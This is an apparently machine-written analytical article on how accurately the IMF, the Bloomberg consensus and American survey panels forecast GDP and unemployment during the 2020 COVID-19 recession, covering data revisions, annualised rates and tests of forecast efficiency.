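# How well economists' forecasts held up in the COVID-19 shock of 2020

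## The 2020 recession and how economic forecasts are scored

The COVID-19 recession of 2020 was a sudden fall in production across most of the world. Production fell because governments imposed restrictions to slow the spread of a new coronavirus and because cautious people stayed home on their own. American output fell faster that spring than in any quarter since official quarterly records began in 1947, but it was rising again within weeks.

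Throughout the COVID-19 shock, economists published forecasts, mainly of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces less the value of those it uses up in production, and the unemployment rate, the share of the labour force that is looking for work and has none. Governments use these forecasts to write budgets, central banks to set interest rates, and firms to decide whether to hire. The forecasters include the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and forecasts growth for nearly every country, as well as treasuries, central banks, and the bank and university economists who answer regular surveys. Forecasts also come from statistical models and, indirectly, from investors, whose trades set share prices. All of them faced the same shock in 2020, which makes it an unusually good year for comparing them.

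### The course of the year

At the end of 2019, macroeconomic forecasters were thinking about a slowdown in China, overvalued assets and the trade war between the United States and China, according to *Economic forecasting in times of COVID-19* (Ferrara and Sheng, 2021). They were not considering a global pandemic. The IMF's January 2020 update did not mention one either, and gave an escalation of the trade war as the main risk, according to *The IMF's Forecasting and Policy Advice Formulation Processes During the Pandemic* (Loungani, Mate and colleagues, 2023), a background paper for the Fund's evaluation office. The World Bank's January report also did not mention a pandemic.

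American forecasters expected a quiet year in 2020. *Forecasting the Economy During COVID-19* (Ross and Ross, 2020), a note for the Yale Program on Financial Stability, tracked the Bloomberg consensus forecast, which is the average or median of the forecasts that economists send to the financial data company Bloomberg. At the start of January, the consensus was 1.7% growth for the year and 3.6% unemployment in the second quarter.

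The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and by the end of that month governments across Europe, in India and in most American states had ordered people to stay at home. Forecasts fell with the lockdowns. Ross and Ross found that the consensus forecast for American growth in the second quarter went from 1.8% to −22% between 12 March and 12 April, and reached −33.5% by late May. These are annualised rates, which magnify a quarterly change roughly fourfold.

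The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body whose committee dates American recessions, put the trough in April. The recession therefore lasted two months, the shortest in records going back to 1854. The previous shortest, in 1980, lasted six months. BNN Bloomberg (2021), reporting the decision, put job losses that spring at 22 million. Many states began to reopen in May. FloorDaily's *GDP Drops 32.9% in Q2, According to Estimate* (2020), a trade-press report, repeats the official account of the quarter: stay-at-home orders in March and April, a partial lifting in May and June, and government payments to households and businesses. Successful results from the first large vaccine trials came out in November, and Britain and the United States began vaccinating in December.

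Official statistics lagged behind events. Ferrara and Sheng point out that the first American GDP figure for the first quarter came out only on 29 April, when the trough month was nearly over. The first figure for the second quarter followed on 30 July, about three months into the recovery, and the committee did not announce its date for the trough until July 2021. So in the weeks when forecasts mattered most, forecasters relied on quickly available data such as weekly claims for unemployment benefit, phone-location data and cinema attendance.

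### What happened, in numbers

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate based on incomplete data and then revise it, sometimes for years. The version available on a given date is called a data vintage. The vintages for 2020 differ enough to change some judgments about forecasters' accuracy, so the table gives figures from two of them.

| Outcome | First published figure | Current figure |
|---|---|---|
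| World GDP, 2020 | −3.5% (January 2021) | −2.7% |
| United States GDP, 2020 | −3.5% (January 2021) | −2.1% |
| Euro area GDP, 2020 | −6.8% (February 2021) | −6.0% |
| United Kingdom GDP, 2020 | −9.9% (February 2021) | −10.0% |
| US GDP, second quarter 2020, annualised rate | −32.9% (July 2020) | −28.0% |
| US GDP, second quarter 2020, plain quarterly change | −9.5% | −7.9% |
| US unemployment, April 2020 | 14.7% (May 2020) | 14.8% |
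| US unemployment, May 2020 | 13.3% (June 2020) | 13.2% |
| US unemployment, December 2020 | 6.7% (January 2021) | 6.7% |

The current annual figures come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and the current quarterly figure comes from *Real Gross Domestic Product* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The first published annual figures come from the IMF for the world, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the European Union's statistical office Eurostat, and Britain's Office for National Statistics. The unemployment rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the changes of a tenth of a point are due to its yearly re-estimate of seasonal adjustment.

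Revisions to nearly every output figure have made the recession look milder. By April 2021 the IMF had already cut its estimate of the fall in world output to 3.3%, as the data company Knoema reported. An early IMF estimate put the fall in developed economies at 4.9%, according to the forklift maker KION Group's *Macroeconomic conditions*; the IMF now puts it at 3.9%. The American revision is proportionally the largest and came late. BEA still put the fall at 3.4% in January 2022 and has since cut that figure by more than a third.

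BEA first estimated GDP growth in the second quarter of 2020 at −32.9%, in *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020). BEA (2020) raised the figure to −31.7% in August, mainly because of better numbers for inventories and consumer spending, and BEA (2020) raised it again to −31.4% in September. Later annual revisions brought it to −28.0%. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the latest annual update covers the period from the first quarter of 2021, so no further change to 2020 was due.

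The IMF's headline figure for the world, in the first row, weights countries by purchasing power, which gives China and India a large share. Weighted at market exchange rates, world output fell 3.0% in 2020. Forecasts that used market weights should be scored against that number.

### Annualised rates

American agencies report quarterly growth at an annualised rate, which is the total change that would result if output kept changing at the same rate for four quarters. If output falls by 9% in a quarter, 0.91 of it is left. Four such quarters in a row would leave 0.91⁴, or about 0.686, of the starting level. The annualised rate is therefore 0.686 − 1 = −0.314, or about −31%. The quarterly change is the fourth root of 0.686, minus 1.

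Annualizing quarterly growth lets readers compare it with growth over a year, and in ordinary quarters it does no harm. In 2020 it caused confusion. The July headline of −32.9% sounded as though the economy had shrunk by a third, but output had fallen 9.5% in the quarter, as the Peter G. Peterson Foundation (2020), an American group concerned with the federal debt, explained when the figure appeared. By coincidence, output was also 9.5% lower than a year earlier.

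Comparisons between countries were more misleading. Eurostat and the British statistics office lead with the quarterly change, without annualizing it, and their first estimates for the second quarter were −12.1% for the euro area and −20.4% for the United Kingdom. The United States had the smallest fall of the three when measured the same way, but its annualized headline figure made it look the worst hit.

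On 29 October 2020, five days before the presidential election, BEA published its first estimate of third-quarter growth, an annualised 33.1%. Chaining the first three quarters' growth rates together puts output still about 3.5% below its level at the end of 2019, even though the third-quarter rate was larger than the 31.4% annualised fall then estimated for the second quarter. A percentage gain on a smaller base adds less output than the same percentage loss removes, and output had also fallen in the first quarter.

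The same chaining explains how a quarter at −28.0% fits inside a year at −2.1%. Annual growth compares one year's average output with the previous year's, so one terrible quarter is averaged with three others. In the current FRED figures, with output in the last quarter of 2019 set at 100, the four quarters of 2020 come out at about 98.7, 90.9, 98.0 and 99.1. Their average is 96.7, which is 2.1% below the 2019 average of 98.7.

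*How Macroeconomic Forecasters Adjusted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ho 2021), a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gives the fall in output in the second quarter of 2020 as 33% in one place and 10% in another. Both figures are correct, because the first is annualised and the second measures output against the end of 2019. Ho also puts the quarter's fall at more than four times any other since 1948. But in the official series, output fell at an annualised rate of 10.0% in early 1958, so the 2020 fall was about three times as large as the next largest.

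### Errors, ranges and revisions

Most published forecasts are point forecasts, which give a single number as the expected outcome. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The Bloomberg consensus for American growth in 2020 was 1.7% in January and −5.8% in late May. Against the current figure of −2.1%, the January error is −3.8 points and the May error is +3.7. The January forecast was too high, and after five months of news about the pandemic, the May forecast was too low by about as much.

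Against the first published figure, −3.5%, the errors are −5.2 and +2.3, and the May forecast looks like a clear improvement. Forecasters were trying to predict what the agencies would publish, using the agencies' methods of the day, so an early figure is the fairer test of their skill. The current figure is better for judging how badly a government would have gone wrong by relying on the forecast, because it is the better estimate of what the economy did. Revisions of this size also affect estimates of how fast the economy recovered.

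Unlike a point forecast, a density forecast shows how sure the forecaster is. It assigns probabilities to ranges of possible outcomes, for instance a 10% chance that growth falls below zero, a 60% chance that it lands between zero and 2%, and a 30% chance that it is higher. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the outcomes actually occur. If a forecaster publishes an 80% range for growth in each of fifty quarters and the ranges are well calibrated, about forty of the outcomes will fall inside them. If only thirty do, the ranges were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident. If all fifty do, the ranges were too wide.

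That test needs many outcomes, and 2020 was in a sense only one. An outcome outside a forecaster's 80% range proves little by itself, because one in five outcomes should fall outside it. Forty economists missing the same quarter adds little evidence, since the same virus caused all forty misses. Density forecasts can still be compared on a single event by the probability each gave to what happened. If one forecaster had given a collapse a 1-in-20 chance and another a 1-in-10,000 chance, the collapse would favour the first by a factor of 500.

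Disagreement, the spread of point forecasts across forecasters, differs from the uncertainty each forecaster states, though readers often treat it as a measure of uncertainty. Ten economists can all forecast −6% while each thinks the figure could easily be five points off, or they can scatter between −12% and +1% while each is confident to within a point. Ross and Ross found that the gap between the lowest and highest Bloomberg forecasts for American growth in 2020 widened from 2.9 points on 1 January to 13 points by May; in 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis, it had never passed 7. They took the gap as evidence of great uncertainty. Forecasters probably were unsure, but the gap alone cannot establish that, and it depends on only two forecasts, the lowest and the highest. Ho's brief adds a reason to want stated uncertainty as well, since forecasters with no comparable episode to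 learn from found it unusually hard to say how wide their own ranges should be.

Low disagreement among forecasters can be legitimate, since economists who read the same unemployment claims on the same morning will tend to publish similar numbers. It can also come from herding, which means shifting one's forecast towards the consensus and away from one's own information. For example, an economist is herding if their own work points to −3% but they publish −5% because everyone else is near −6%. Leader-following is the same shift towards an official forecast, such as the IMF's or the central bank's. Both habits make a consensus look better supported than it is, because the published forecasts leave out private evidence that would have changed it.

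A forecast revision is the change between successive forecasts of the same outcome. In April 2020 the IMF cut its forecast of world growth that year to −3%, a revision of −6.3 points from its January forecast of 3.3%, in a text reprinted in AKIpress' *Real GDP growth 2020 in 194 countries (IMF statistics)* (2020). Revisions show how quickly forecasters take in news. If a forecaster uses all the news immediately, earlier revisions should not help predict later ones.

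A nowcast estimates the current quarter's GDP before the official figure is out. It can be scored like any other forecast, usually against the first official figure published. A scenario projects what would happen under stated assumptions, such as a three-month lockdown, and is not presented as the most likely outcome. It can be evaluated by checking whether its assumptions came true and, if they did, whether the economy then behaved as projected. Newspapers in 2020 frequently did not check the assumptions.

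### Foreseeing the pandemic, and forecasting once it had arrived

Judging the forecasters of 2020 means asking whether somebody should have forecast the pandemic and, separately, how well the forecasters did once they knew about it.

The point forecasts published in January 2020 are weak evidence of whether economists had allowed for the risk of a pandemic. Suppose an economist had believed that any given year had a 1-in-50 chance of a pandemic that would take 6 percentage points off world growth. Allowing for it would have lowered the IMF's forecast of 3.3% by 0.02 × 6, or 0.12 of a point, to about 3.2%. The error at the end of the year would have been practically the same with or without the adjustment.

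The difference would have shown in a list of risks, or in how much probability a density forecast put on growth far below zero. Leaving a pandemic out there is harder to excuse, because there was a precedent. Ross and Ross studied the 1918 influenza and found that American output per head fell to 11 points below its trend, though they warn that the end of the First World War and high inflation complicate the comparison. Pandemics were a known risk, even if their timing was not predictable, but the IMF and the World Bank did not mention one in their January discussions.

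The second question has no clear starting date. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and Loungani and colleagues write that during February it became clear inside the IMF that the April forecasts would have to take account of the virus. Yet on 12 March, the day after the World Health Organization's declaration, the Bloomberg consensus for second-quarter growth was a tenth of a percentage point higher than at New Year. Part of the reason is probably that old forecasts can stay in the average for weeks until members update them. Even so, this was a poor result for a figure that people used as a summary of current opinion.

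From late March, forecasters could no longer blame surprise, but their task was still unusual. Ferrara and Sheng stress that economic outcomes now depended on the course of the disease, which economists had no special ability to predict, and on relief spending that governments were improvising. The large structural models in common use did not account for pandemics. Ross and Ross describe how forecasters worked around this by estimating the damage to each industry from mobility data and lockdown rules, adding it up, and feeding the total into the usual model as a demand shock. Forecasters often estimated unemployment last, using the rule of thumb that a 10% output shortfall raises the unemployment rate by 5 points. Each stage required judgment, so even a careful forecaster could be off by several points. A fair score for spring 2020 forecasts therefore considers the width of the stated ranges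 and the speed of correction, as well as the size of the error.

### The record before 2020

Forecasters entered 2020 with a long, well-studied record that is respectable in normal times. Ross and Ross note that the American economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly survey, do best one quarter ahead, where they beat simple rules such as assuming no change, and are less accurate at longer horizons.

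The IMF's growth forecasts have tended to be optimistic. Drawing on earlier evaluations, Loungani and colleagues attribute most of this to forecasters failing to predict recessions and adjusting slowly during them. They are lenient about the first failing, because recessions often follow events whose timing nobody can know, but call the second "less excusable". By the time forecasters revise, they can already see the bad news. Forecasts for countries borrowing from the IMF had another source of optimism, because staff and government had to agree on an outlook that made the debts look repayable.

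Private economists did no better in this respect. Loungani and colleagues separately averaged the successive forecasts from the IMF and from Consensus Economics, a firm that polls mostly private forecasters, before and during national recessions from 1990 to 2019. Both averages fell gradually towards the eventual outcome. Because news of a crisis seldom arrives at a steady pace, they took the gradual decline as a sign that forecasters left part of what they knew out of their forecasts. Averaging weakens that inference somewhat, because sharp cuts made at different times in different countries would also produce a smooth curve. It is harder to explain the lateness of the cuts this way, since studies of individual recessions also found forecasters still cutting their forecasts well into the year of the recession.

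Anyone who knew that history in March 2020 would have expected forecasts to come down too little and too late.

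## The IMF's forecasts of world growth in 2020

The IMF was late to cut its forecast of world growth in 2020, but it cut far enough. In mid-April, a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the staff lowered the forecast from 3.3% to −3.0%. That figure is within half a percentage point of every later IMF estimate of actual growth that year. In June they cut the forecast again, to −4.9%, and over the following year they reversed that second cut.

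| Published | World growth in 2020 | Same forecasts, October 2020 weights | Change, like for like |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 3.3% | | |
| April 2020 | −3.0% | −3.3% | −6.3 |
| June 2020 | −4.9% | −5.2% | −1.9 |
| October 2020 | −4.4% | −4.4% | +0.8 |
| January 2021 | −3.5% | | +0.9 |
| April 2021 | −3.3% | | +0.2 |
| October 2021 | −3.1% | | +0.2 |
| Current | −2.7% | | +0.4 |

The figures come from the IMF's main forecasting report, the *World Economic Outlook*, published in April and October of both 2020 and 2021, and from the *World Economic Outlook Update* of June 2020 and January 2021. The figures published in 2021 are estimates, because 2020 was already over.

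The third column is needed because the IMF changed its country weights in October 2020. New price surveys raised the advanced economies' share of world output, measured by purchasing power, from 40% to 43%. Those economies were shrinking fastest, so June's national forecasts, which had averaged −4.9%, averaged −5.2% with the new weights, as the IMF explains in a footnote. Its table of changes implies that April's −3.0% becomes about −3.3%. October's −4.4% is 0.5 points higher than the figure published in June, but with the new weights the upward revision was 0.8 points.

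### How the staff made the forecasts

In a normal forecasting round, the IMF's Research Department sends a memorandum to the country desks, the economists who follow each member country. It sets out common assumptions about commodity prices, interest rates and growth in the largest economies, which the desks combine with their local knowledge. In early 2020 the department took over much more of the work, and Loungani and colleagues describe three memoranda that it sent within three weeks.

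The first memorandum, dated 26 February, still treated the virus mainly as a Chinese problem with effects abroad. It told desks to allow for weaker Chinese demand and broken supply chains, and warned that further downgrades were very likely. By 4 March the staff had spent several days talking to epidemiologists, who agreed that the virus would reach nearly every country within months. The new memorandum therefore told all desks to assume disruption at home, concentrated in the second quarter and followed by recovery. On 18 March the Research Department estimated that the disruption would take an average of 4.5 percentage points off annual growth in China, the United States, Britain and the four big euro area economies, and told desks for emerging markets to consider cuts at least as large.

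On 4 March, IMF economists were already planning for a worldwide outbreak. Eight days later, the Bloomberg consensus forecast for American growth in the second quarter was still above its New Year level. The IMF gave the public only hints of what its staff expected. The managing director told reporters on 4 March that the outlook had shifted towards a more adverse scenario, and on 23 March the IMF said it expected a recession at least as bad as that of the global financial crisis. Its published forecast for world growth in 2020 stayed at 3.3% until 14 April. Some members of the IMF's Executive Board later said that the staff could have briefed them a little sooner. Most of the delay in updating the forecast came from the publishing calendar, which made the IMF's economists look slower to react than they were.

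In the April forecast, IMF staff explicitly assumed that the pandemic would fade in the second half of 2020. They also assumed that countries with severe outbreaks would lose about 8% of the year's working days and other countries about 5%. They then added losses from tighter credit, weaker exports and cheaper commodities. The method was crude, but several desks told the evaluators that they had welcomed the guidance because many countries had no reported cases yet and local information was scarce.

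For the June forecast the staff had a better tool, a framework they built in April and May to estimate each country's monthly output from its restrictions on movement and mix of industries. They joined it to their existing model of the G20 economies. Another memorandum in May urged desks to "consider projecting stronger hits". The staff published the update a month earlier than usual and cut their forecasts for nearly every large economy. In the IMF's *Transcript of the Press Conference* (2020), its chief economist attributes the downgrade partly to a worse first half than expected. The staff also now assumed that social distancing would last into the second half, that the lockdowns had done more lasting damage, and that new safety rules would make surviving firms less productive.

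Second-quarter output in the United States and the euro area fell by less than IMF staff had projected in June. China also did better than projected, while India, Mexico, Korea and the Philippines did worse. In October the staff raised their forecast for world growth because of these results, but stalled reopening and rising infections made the increase smaller. Output in the second half of the year was also higher than the October forecast, despite the new waves of infection.

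### Why April came out nearly right

The pandemic did not fade in the second half of 2020, although the forecast had assumed it would. By late September the IMF had counted more than 33 million confirmed infections, up from 7 million in June, and over a million deaths. The forecast held up despite this wrong assumption, and the breakdown by country group in the table shows how. A positive error means that the forecast was too low, and the outcomes are those the IMF published in October 2021.

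| | April forecast | June forecast | Outcome | April error | June error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −3.0% | −4.9% | −3.1% | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| Advanced economies | −6.1% | −8.0% | −4.5% | +1.6 | +3.5 |
| United States | −5.9% | −8.0% | −3.4% | +2.5 | +4.6 |
| Euro area | −7.5% | −10.2% | −6.3% | +1.2 | +3.9 |
| Japan | −5.2% | −5.8% | −4.6% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Emerging and developing economies | −1.0% | −3.0% | −2.1% | −1.1 | +0.9 |
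| Emerging and developing Asia | 1.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −1.8 | 0.0 |

In April, IMF staff were too pessimistic about advanced economies and too optimistic about emerging and developing economies, and the two errors largely offset each other in the world average. On the October 2020 weights, advanced economies have a weight of 43%, so their error of +1.6 points adds about 0.7 to the world error. Emerging and developing economies have a weight of 57% and an error of −0.9 points on those weights, which subtracts about 0.5 and leaves a world error of 0.2 points.

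The accuracy of the IMF's April 2020 forecast depends on how countries are weighted. At market exchange rates, which give rich countries more weight and leave less to offset the error in their forecasts, the IMF forecast growth of −4.2%. The current figure is −3.0%, so the forecast was 1.2 points too low. With purchasing-power weights, the forecast differs from the current figure by only 0.3 points.

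A second pair of errors probably offset each other within individual countries. The staff expected a short epidemic, which made their forecasts too high, but they also seem to have overestimated how much output an economy loses during an epidemic, which made them too low. In the United States, infections rose sharply after the April forecast, yet output growth was still 2.5 percentage points above the forecast, so the second mistake must have been larger there. In India the first mistake was larger, and the staff cut their forecast from growth of 1.9% in April to a fall of 10.3% in October because the lockdown lasted longer than they had expected. Separating the two mistakes exactly would require rerunning the April forecast with the true course of the epidemic.

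Government relief accounts for some of the strength in rich countries. By October their new tax and spending measures came to more than 9% of GDP, and the European Union had agreed a €750 billion recovery fund that did not exist in April. In April 2021 the IMF estimated that the fall in world output could have been three times as large without such support, though it said the figure was hard to estimate precisely. The April forecasters had already counted on help from governments and central banks, so only the help they had not foreseen can explain their error.

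Brookings' *The world economy in 2020* (2020), a commentary published that April, suggested that the IMF might be exaggerating the contraction, because it had done so before. In April 2009 the IMF had forecast that world output would fall by 1.3% that year and grow by 1.9% the next, but it fell by 0.7% and then grew by 5.1%. In 2020 the IMF's forecasts for America and Europe were again too pessimistic, but its forecast for the world as a whole became too pessimistic only in June.

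### June against the other forecasters

Before the pandemic, the IMF and the Consensus Economics average had almost the same forecast for world growth in 2020. Both fell sharply in April, the IMF's by more. In June both were too low, and the IMF's was further off. Loungani and colleagues trace most of that gap to the advanced economies. They also found that, among the ten largest economies, the IMF's June forecast had a larger error than the Consensus forecast for all but India.

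The IMF's forecasts were less accurate than the Consensus in nine of ten comparisons, but the ten results are not independent. All ten IMF forecasts drew on the same central guidance and assumed that distancing would hold recovery back, so a single misjudgment could explain all nine. The Consensus also has a built-in advantage because it averages about twenty forecasters per country, whose individual errors partly cancel. Still, private forecasters had much the same data in June and came closer, so the evidence then available did not require a forecast as low as −8.0% for the United States.

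The World Bank's June forecast for world output was −5.2% at market exchange rates. The IMF's June forecast on the same basis was −6.1%, almost a point lower. PBS's *IMF downgrades outlook for global economy in face of virus* described the Bank's forecast as broadly in line with the IMF's, but it used the IMF's −4.9% figure, which is not calculated at market exchange rates. Against the current outcome figure of −3.0%, the Bank's error was +2.2 points and the IMF's +3.1. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, gave two scenarios that June and no baseline. The evaluators scored the average of the two, which the OECD had not itself offered as a forecast.

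Loungani and colleagues also charted the June errors for every country. Their charts must show the forecast minus the outcome, rather than the usual outcome minus forecast, because they give a median of −3.4 for advanced economies, where growth was higher than forecast. The IMF had forecast −8.0% for the group and the outcome was −4.5%. With the signs reversed, the medians are as follows.

| Countries | Median error, June 2020 forecasts |
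|---|---|
| All | +1.1 |
| Advanced economies | +3.4 |
| Emerging markets | +0.9 |
| Low-income countries | +0.5 |
| Europe | +3.6 |
| Middle East and Central Asia | +0.7 |
| Asia and the Pacific | +0.6 |
| Western Hemisphere | +0.1 |
| IMF assistance approved in 2020 | +0.9 |
| No assistance approved in 2020 | +1.6 |

The evaluators give a weak argument that central guidance did not bias the forecasts towards gloom. They point out that errors spread fairly evenly on both sides of the median and that many countries did worse than forecast. But if headquarters had pushed every desk's forecast down by a point and the desks had then made their own unrelated mistakes, the errors would also spread evenly around a median of about one point. The Consensus forecast supports their claim better, because it was too low in June without any such guidance. The IMF's extra pessimism could still have come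 from headquarters.

The evaluators found less evidence of another past error. After the financial crisis the IMF had underestimated how much budget cuts reduce growth, so its forecasts for 2010 and after were most wrong where governments planned the deepest cuts. In 2020 the errors in its growth forecasts had little relation to the forecast changes in government budgets. The evaluators judged that the IMF's bigger error in these years was in forecasting 2021 inflation.

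### Were the revisions efficient?

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a way to judge forecasts from their revisions alone. If each forecast of an event, such as growth in 2020, uses everything known at the time, nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the earlier ones. If IMF economists had good reason in April to expect a two-point cut in June, they should have published −5.0% in April instead of −3.0%.

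An efficient forecast is the expected outcome given today's information, so today's best guess of next quarter's forecast is today's forecast. The expected revision is therefore zero, whatever the last revision was, and over many revisions, each should be uncorrelated with the one before. A positive correlation means that cuts tend to follow cuts, because the forecaster is responding to news gradually. A negative correlation means that the forecaster tends to overreact and then reverse course.

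Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had already found that forecasters absorbed shocks slowly, as they would if they disliked large, rapid changes. A Bank of England paper, *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, uses a companion test of whether past revisions predict the forecast's final error, which they also should not do.

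Forecasts in earlier recessions had moved smoothly towards the outcome, but the IMF's overshot it in June 2020 and then moved back. Applying this reasoning to 2020, Loungani and colleagues praise the "zig-zag" as a sign of efficiency. Nordhaus's argument does not go that far. Under his test, revisions should have no pattern, so a forecaster who reliably overshoots and then moves back also fails. The comparison is also uneven, since it sets an average over many recessions beside a single one.

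The IMF's like-for-like revisions to its forecast of 2020 world growth changed direction only once. They were −6.3, −1.9, +0.8 and +0.9 percentage points up to January 2021, followed by +0.2, +0.2 and +0.4. From October 2020 onwards, the direction of each revision correctly predicted the direction of the next.

That run of rises seems to show that the IMF's staff learned slowly. In the June update, they noted that furloughed Americans had begun returning to work in May and that financial markets had rebounded, though they described the rebound as disconnected from economic prospects. By October they had seen second-quarter output in America and Europe beat their forecasts, but they allowed for only part of that resilience in the second half, and in January they raised the figure again by slightly more than they had in October. The last three rises are weaker evidence of slow learning because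 they reflect changes to the national accounts, which forecasters do not control.

Four revisions are too few to show whether the IMF was slow to take in news. They changed direction only once, but if each revision were equally likely to go up or down regardless of the one before, a series of four would have a 50% chance of changing direction at most once. The sizes of the revisions do not help much either. Multiplying each revision by the next gives 12.0, −1.5 and 0.7. The total is strongly positive, which suggests slow adjustment, but only because of the first pair, the two cuts in the spring. Without that pair, the total is slightly negative, which suggests the opposite.

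*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) deals with a shortage of revisions by pooling them across several events. Adding more countries from 2020 would provide little new information, because the same virus drove all their revisions. The 1990–2019 record covers many separate recessions, so the evaluators' evidence that the IMF used to be slow to revise its forecasts is much stronger than their evidence that it had become efficient.

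The size of the first cut is better evidence that the IMF's forecasting had improved. By 14 April the staff had lowered their January forecast by 6.3 percentage points, out of the 6.8 points that separated it from the first published outcome. They had barely started revising at a comparable stage of the previous crisis. *The IMF's Growth Forecasts for Poor Countries Don't Match Its COVID Narrative* (Sandefur and Subramanian, 2020) reports that the IMF's October 2008 forecasts for 2009 were wrong by an average of 4.5 points.

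### Too rosy or too gloomy

Sandefur and Subramanian made a different criticism, published in May 2020 by the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute. IMF leaders were describing a crisis that would hit every country and might hit poor ones hardest, but the IMF's April forecasts showed growth falling more in advanced economies than in emerging and developing ones, by 8.4 percentage points between 2019 and 2020 compared with 5.3.

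The two economists tried to explain the gap of 3.1 points. Using 88 countries, they regressed the forecast fall in growth on an indicator for developing countries, then controlled for factors that might have made the shock milder there. These included dependence on exports, tourism, commodities and remittances, a history of IMF programmes, the strictness of lockdowns, the drop in movement recorded by Google, and case numbers. Developing countries' external weaknesses mostly implied a worse slump, and their lockdowns were about as strict as those in rich countries.

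India was Sandefur and Subramanian's starkest example of an optimistic forecast. Its lockdown index averaged 40 out of 100 up to the forecast date, compared with 28 in advanced economies, and its announced relief was 1.1% of GDP, compared with 7.8%. Yet the IMF expected its growth to fall by only 2.4 percentage points. The World Bank was more optimistic than the IMF, forecasting average growth of −0.7% for the 54 developing countries in the sample, compared with the IMF's −2.3%. Sandefur and Subramanian also suspected a political motive, because a higher growth forecast makes a country appear to need less outside money, which suits a lender that cannot or will not raise more.

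The group totals support much of their criticism of the April forecasts. The IMF forecast then that growth would fall from its 2019 rate by 7.8 percentage points in advanced economies and 4.7 in the others, the same gap of 3.1. In the October 2021 figures the falls are 6.2 and 5.8, a gap of 0.4. The critics were right that the forecast gap was too wide, but more than half of the correction came from advanced economies doing better than forecast. The forecasts for developing countries were only about a point too high.

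By June, the charge that the IMF was too optimistic no longer fitted its forecasts for 2020. The staff had cut their forecast for emerging and developing economies to −3.0%, below the eventual −2.1%, and the median low-income country went on to beat its June forecast by half a percentage point. Campaigners kept making the charge. *Over optimistic IMF forecasts risk dire consequences for Covid-19 response*, published by the Bretton Woods Project in autumn 2020, argued that overly optimistic forecasts would lead creditors to postpone poor countries' debt payments when the debts needed to be cancelled. IMF forecasts had been too optimistic in the past. Those for developing countries from 1990 to 2016 averaged 0.42 percentage points above the growth figures published later.

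The IMF's forecasts had also tended to be too optimistic for countries that were borrowing from it. In June 2020 the median forecast for countries with approved assistance was too low by 0.9 points, so the old bias did not reappear in the typical case. Forecasts for countries without assistance were too low by more, 1.6 points, but that group includes most of the rich countries, where the IMF was most pessimistic, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of lending.

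Brazil's government complained that the IMF was too pessimistic. The IMF had forecast a fall of 5.3% for Brazil in April, 9.1% in June and 5.8% in October. Brazilian officials criticized the forecasts in public, and the dispute was in the *Financial Times* by December 2021. The June forecast was far too pessimistic, but the IMF also made large errors for the United States, France, Germany and Russia, and the Consensus was too pessimistic about Brazil as well. The IMF staff were not generally too pessimistic about the region, since the median error for the Western Hemisphere was only a tenth of a point. Some IMF staff and board members made a milder complaint, that the early guidance had wrongly assumed lockdowns would hurt poorer economies as much as rich ones. The evaluators found no such pattern in the errors, and the June errors were largest in the advanced economies.

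The critics' argument that the IMF was too optimistic was stronger for 2021. Campaigners had objected to the quick rebounds that the IMF projected for indebted countries, and its forecasts of 2021 growth in low-income countries fell almost steadily from one report to the next, as those governments ran short of money for relief and had trouble getting vaccines. Nordhaus's test is designed to detect this kind of steady run of cuts.

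## Three panels of American economists

In the spring of 2020, IMF country desks took their assumptions from headquarters, but American banks, consultancies and universities made their own forecasts, which three regular surveys collected. In May, the economists on all three panels forecast the second quarter's fall almost exactly, but they expected a much slower recovery than the one that followed.

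The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters once a quarter. Between 35 and 42 people from banks, consultancies, trade associations and universities answered each round in 2020. They gave point forecasts, which the Philadelphia Fed summarises by the median, and density forecasts, which it averages.

The *Wall Street Journal* polled its panel every month and reported the average. In March, 55 business, financial and academic economists responded.

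The news site FiveThirtyEight and the University of Chicago's Initiative on Global Markets (IGM) started the third panel in response to the pandemic. About 30 academic macroeconomists answered each of its ten rounds, from late May to 12 October. The Kent Clark Center's *Economic Outlook Survey* archives the rounds. Allan Timmermann of the University of California, San Diego, and Jonathan Wright of Johns Hopkins University oversaw the survey, and both are among the 31 respondents that FiveThirtyEight/IGM (2020) listed with the first round. Only one of those 31, Robert Barbera of Johns Hopkins, appears on the Philadelphia Fed's published list, which is incomplete.

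In May 2020 the Philadelphia Fed's panel and the Journal's had practically the same forecast for the year, although their headline figures differed. The Philadelphia median was −5.6% and the Journal average −6.6%, but the Philadelphia figure compares average output in 2020 with average output in 2019, while the Journal's compares the last quarter of 2020 with the last quarter of 2019. On the Journal's measure, the Philadelphia panel's quarterly medians also gave a fall of 6.6%.

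### How fast the forecasts fell

Forecasters became more optimistic in February. The Philadelphia panel raised its growth forecast for 2020 from 1.8% to 2.0% and cut the probability of a fall in first-quarter output from 18.1% to 12.5%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), but output did fall that quarter. A recession started in February, but only 10.8% of the Journal's panel that month expected one to start in 2020, according to EconomicGreenfield's blog post *The February 2020 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2020).

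The Journal's monthly averages give the best record of what happened next. The growth figures for 2020 run from fourth quarter to fourth quarter.

| Published | Restrictions at the time | Second quarter, annualised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | None | | 1.9% |
| 13 February | Wuhan locked down since 23 January | 1.9% | |
| 12 March | Italy locked down; no American state had ordered people to stay home | −0.1% | 1.2% |
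| 8 April | Stay-at-home orders in most American states | −25% | −4.9% |
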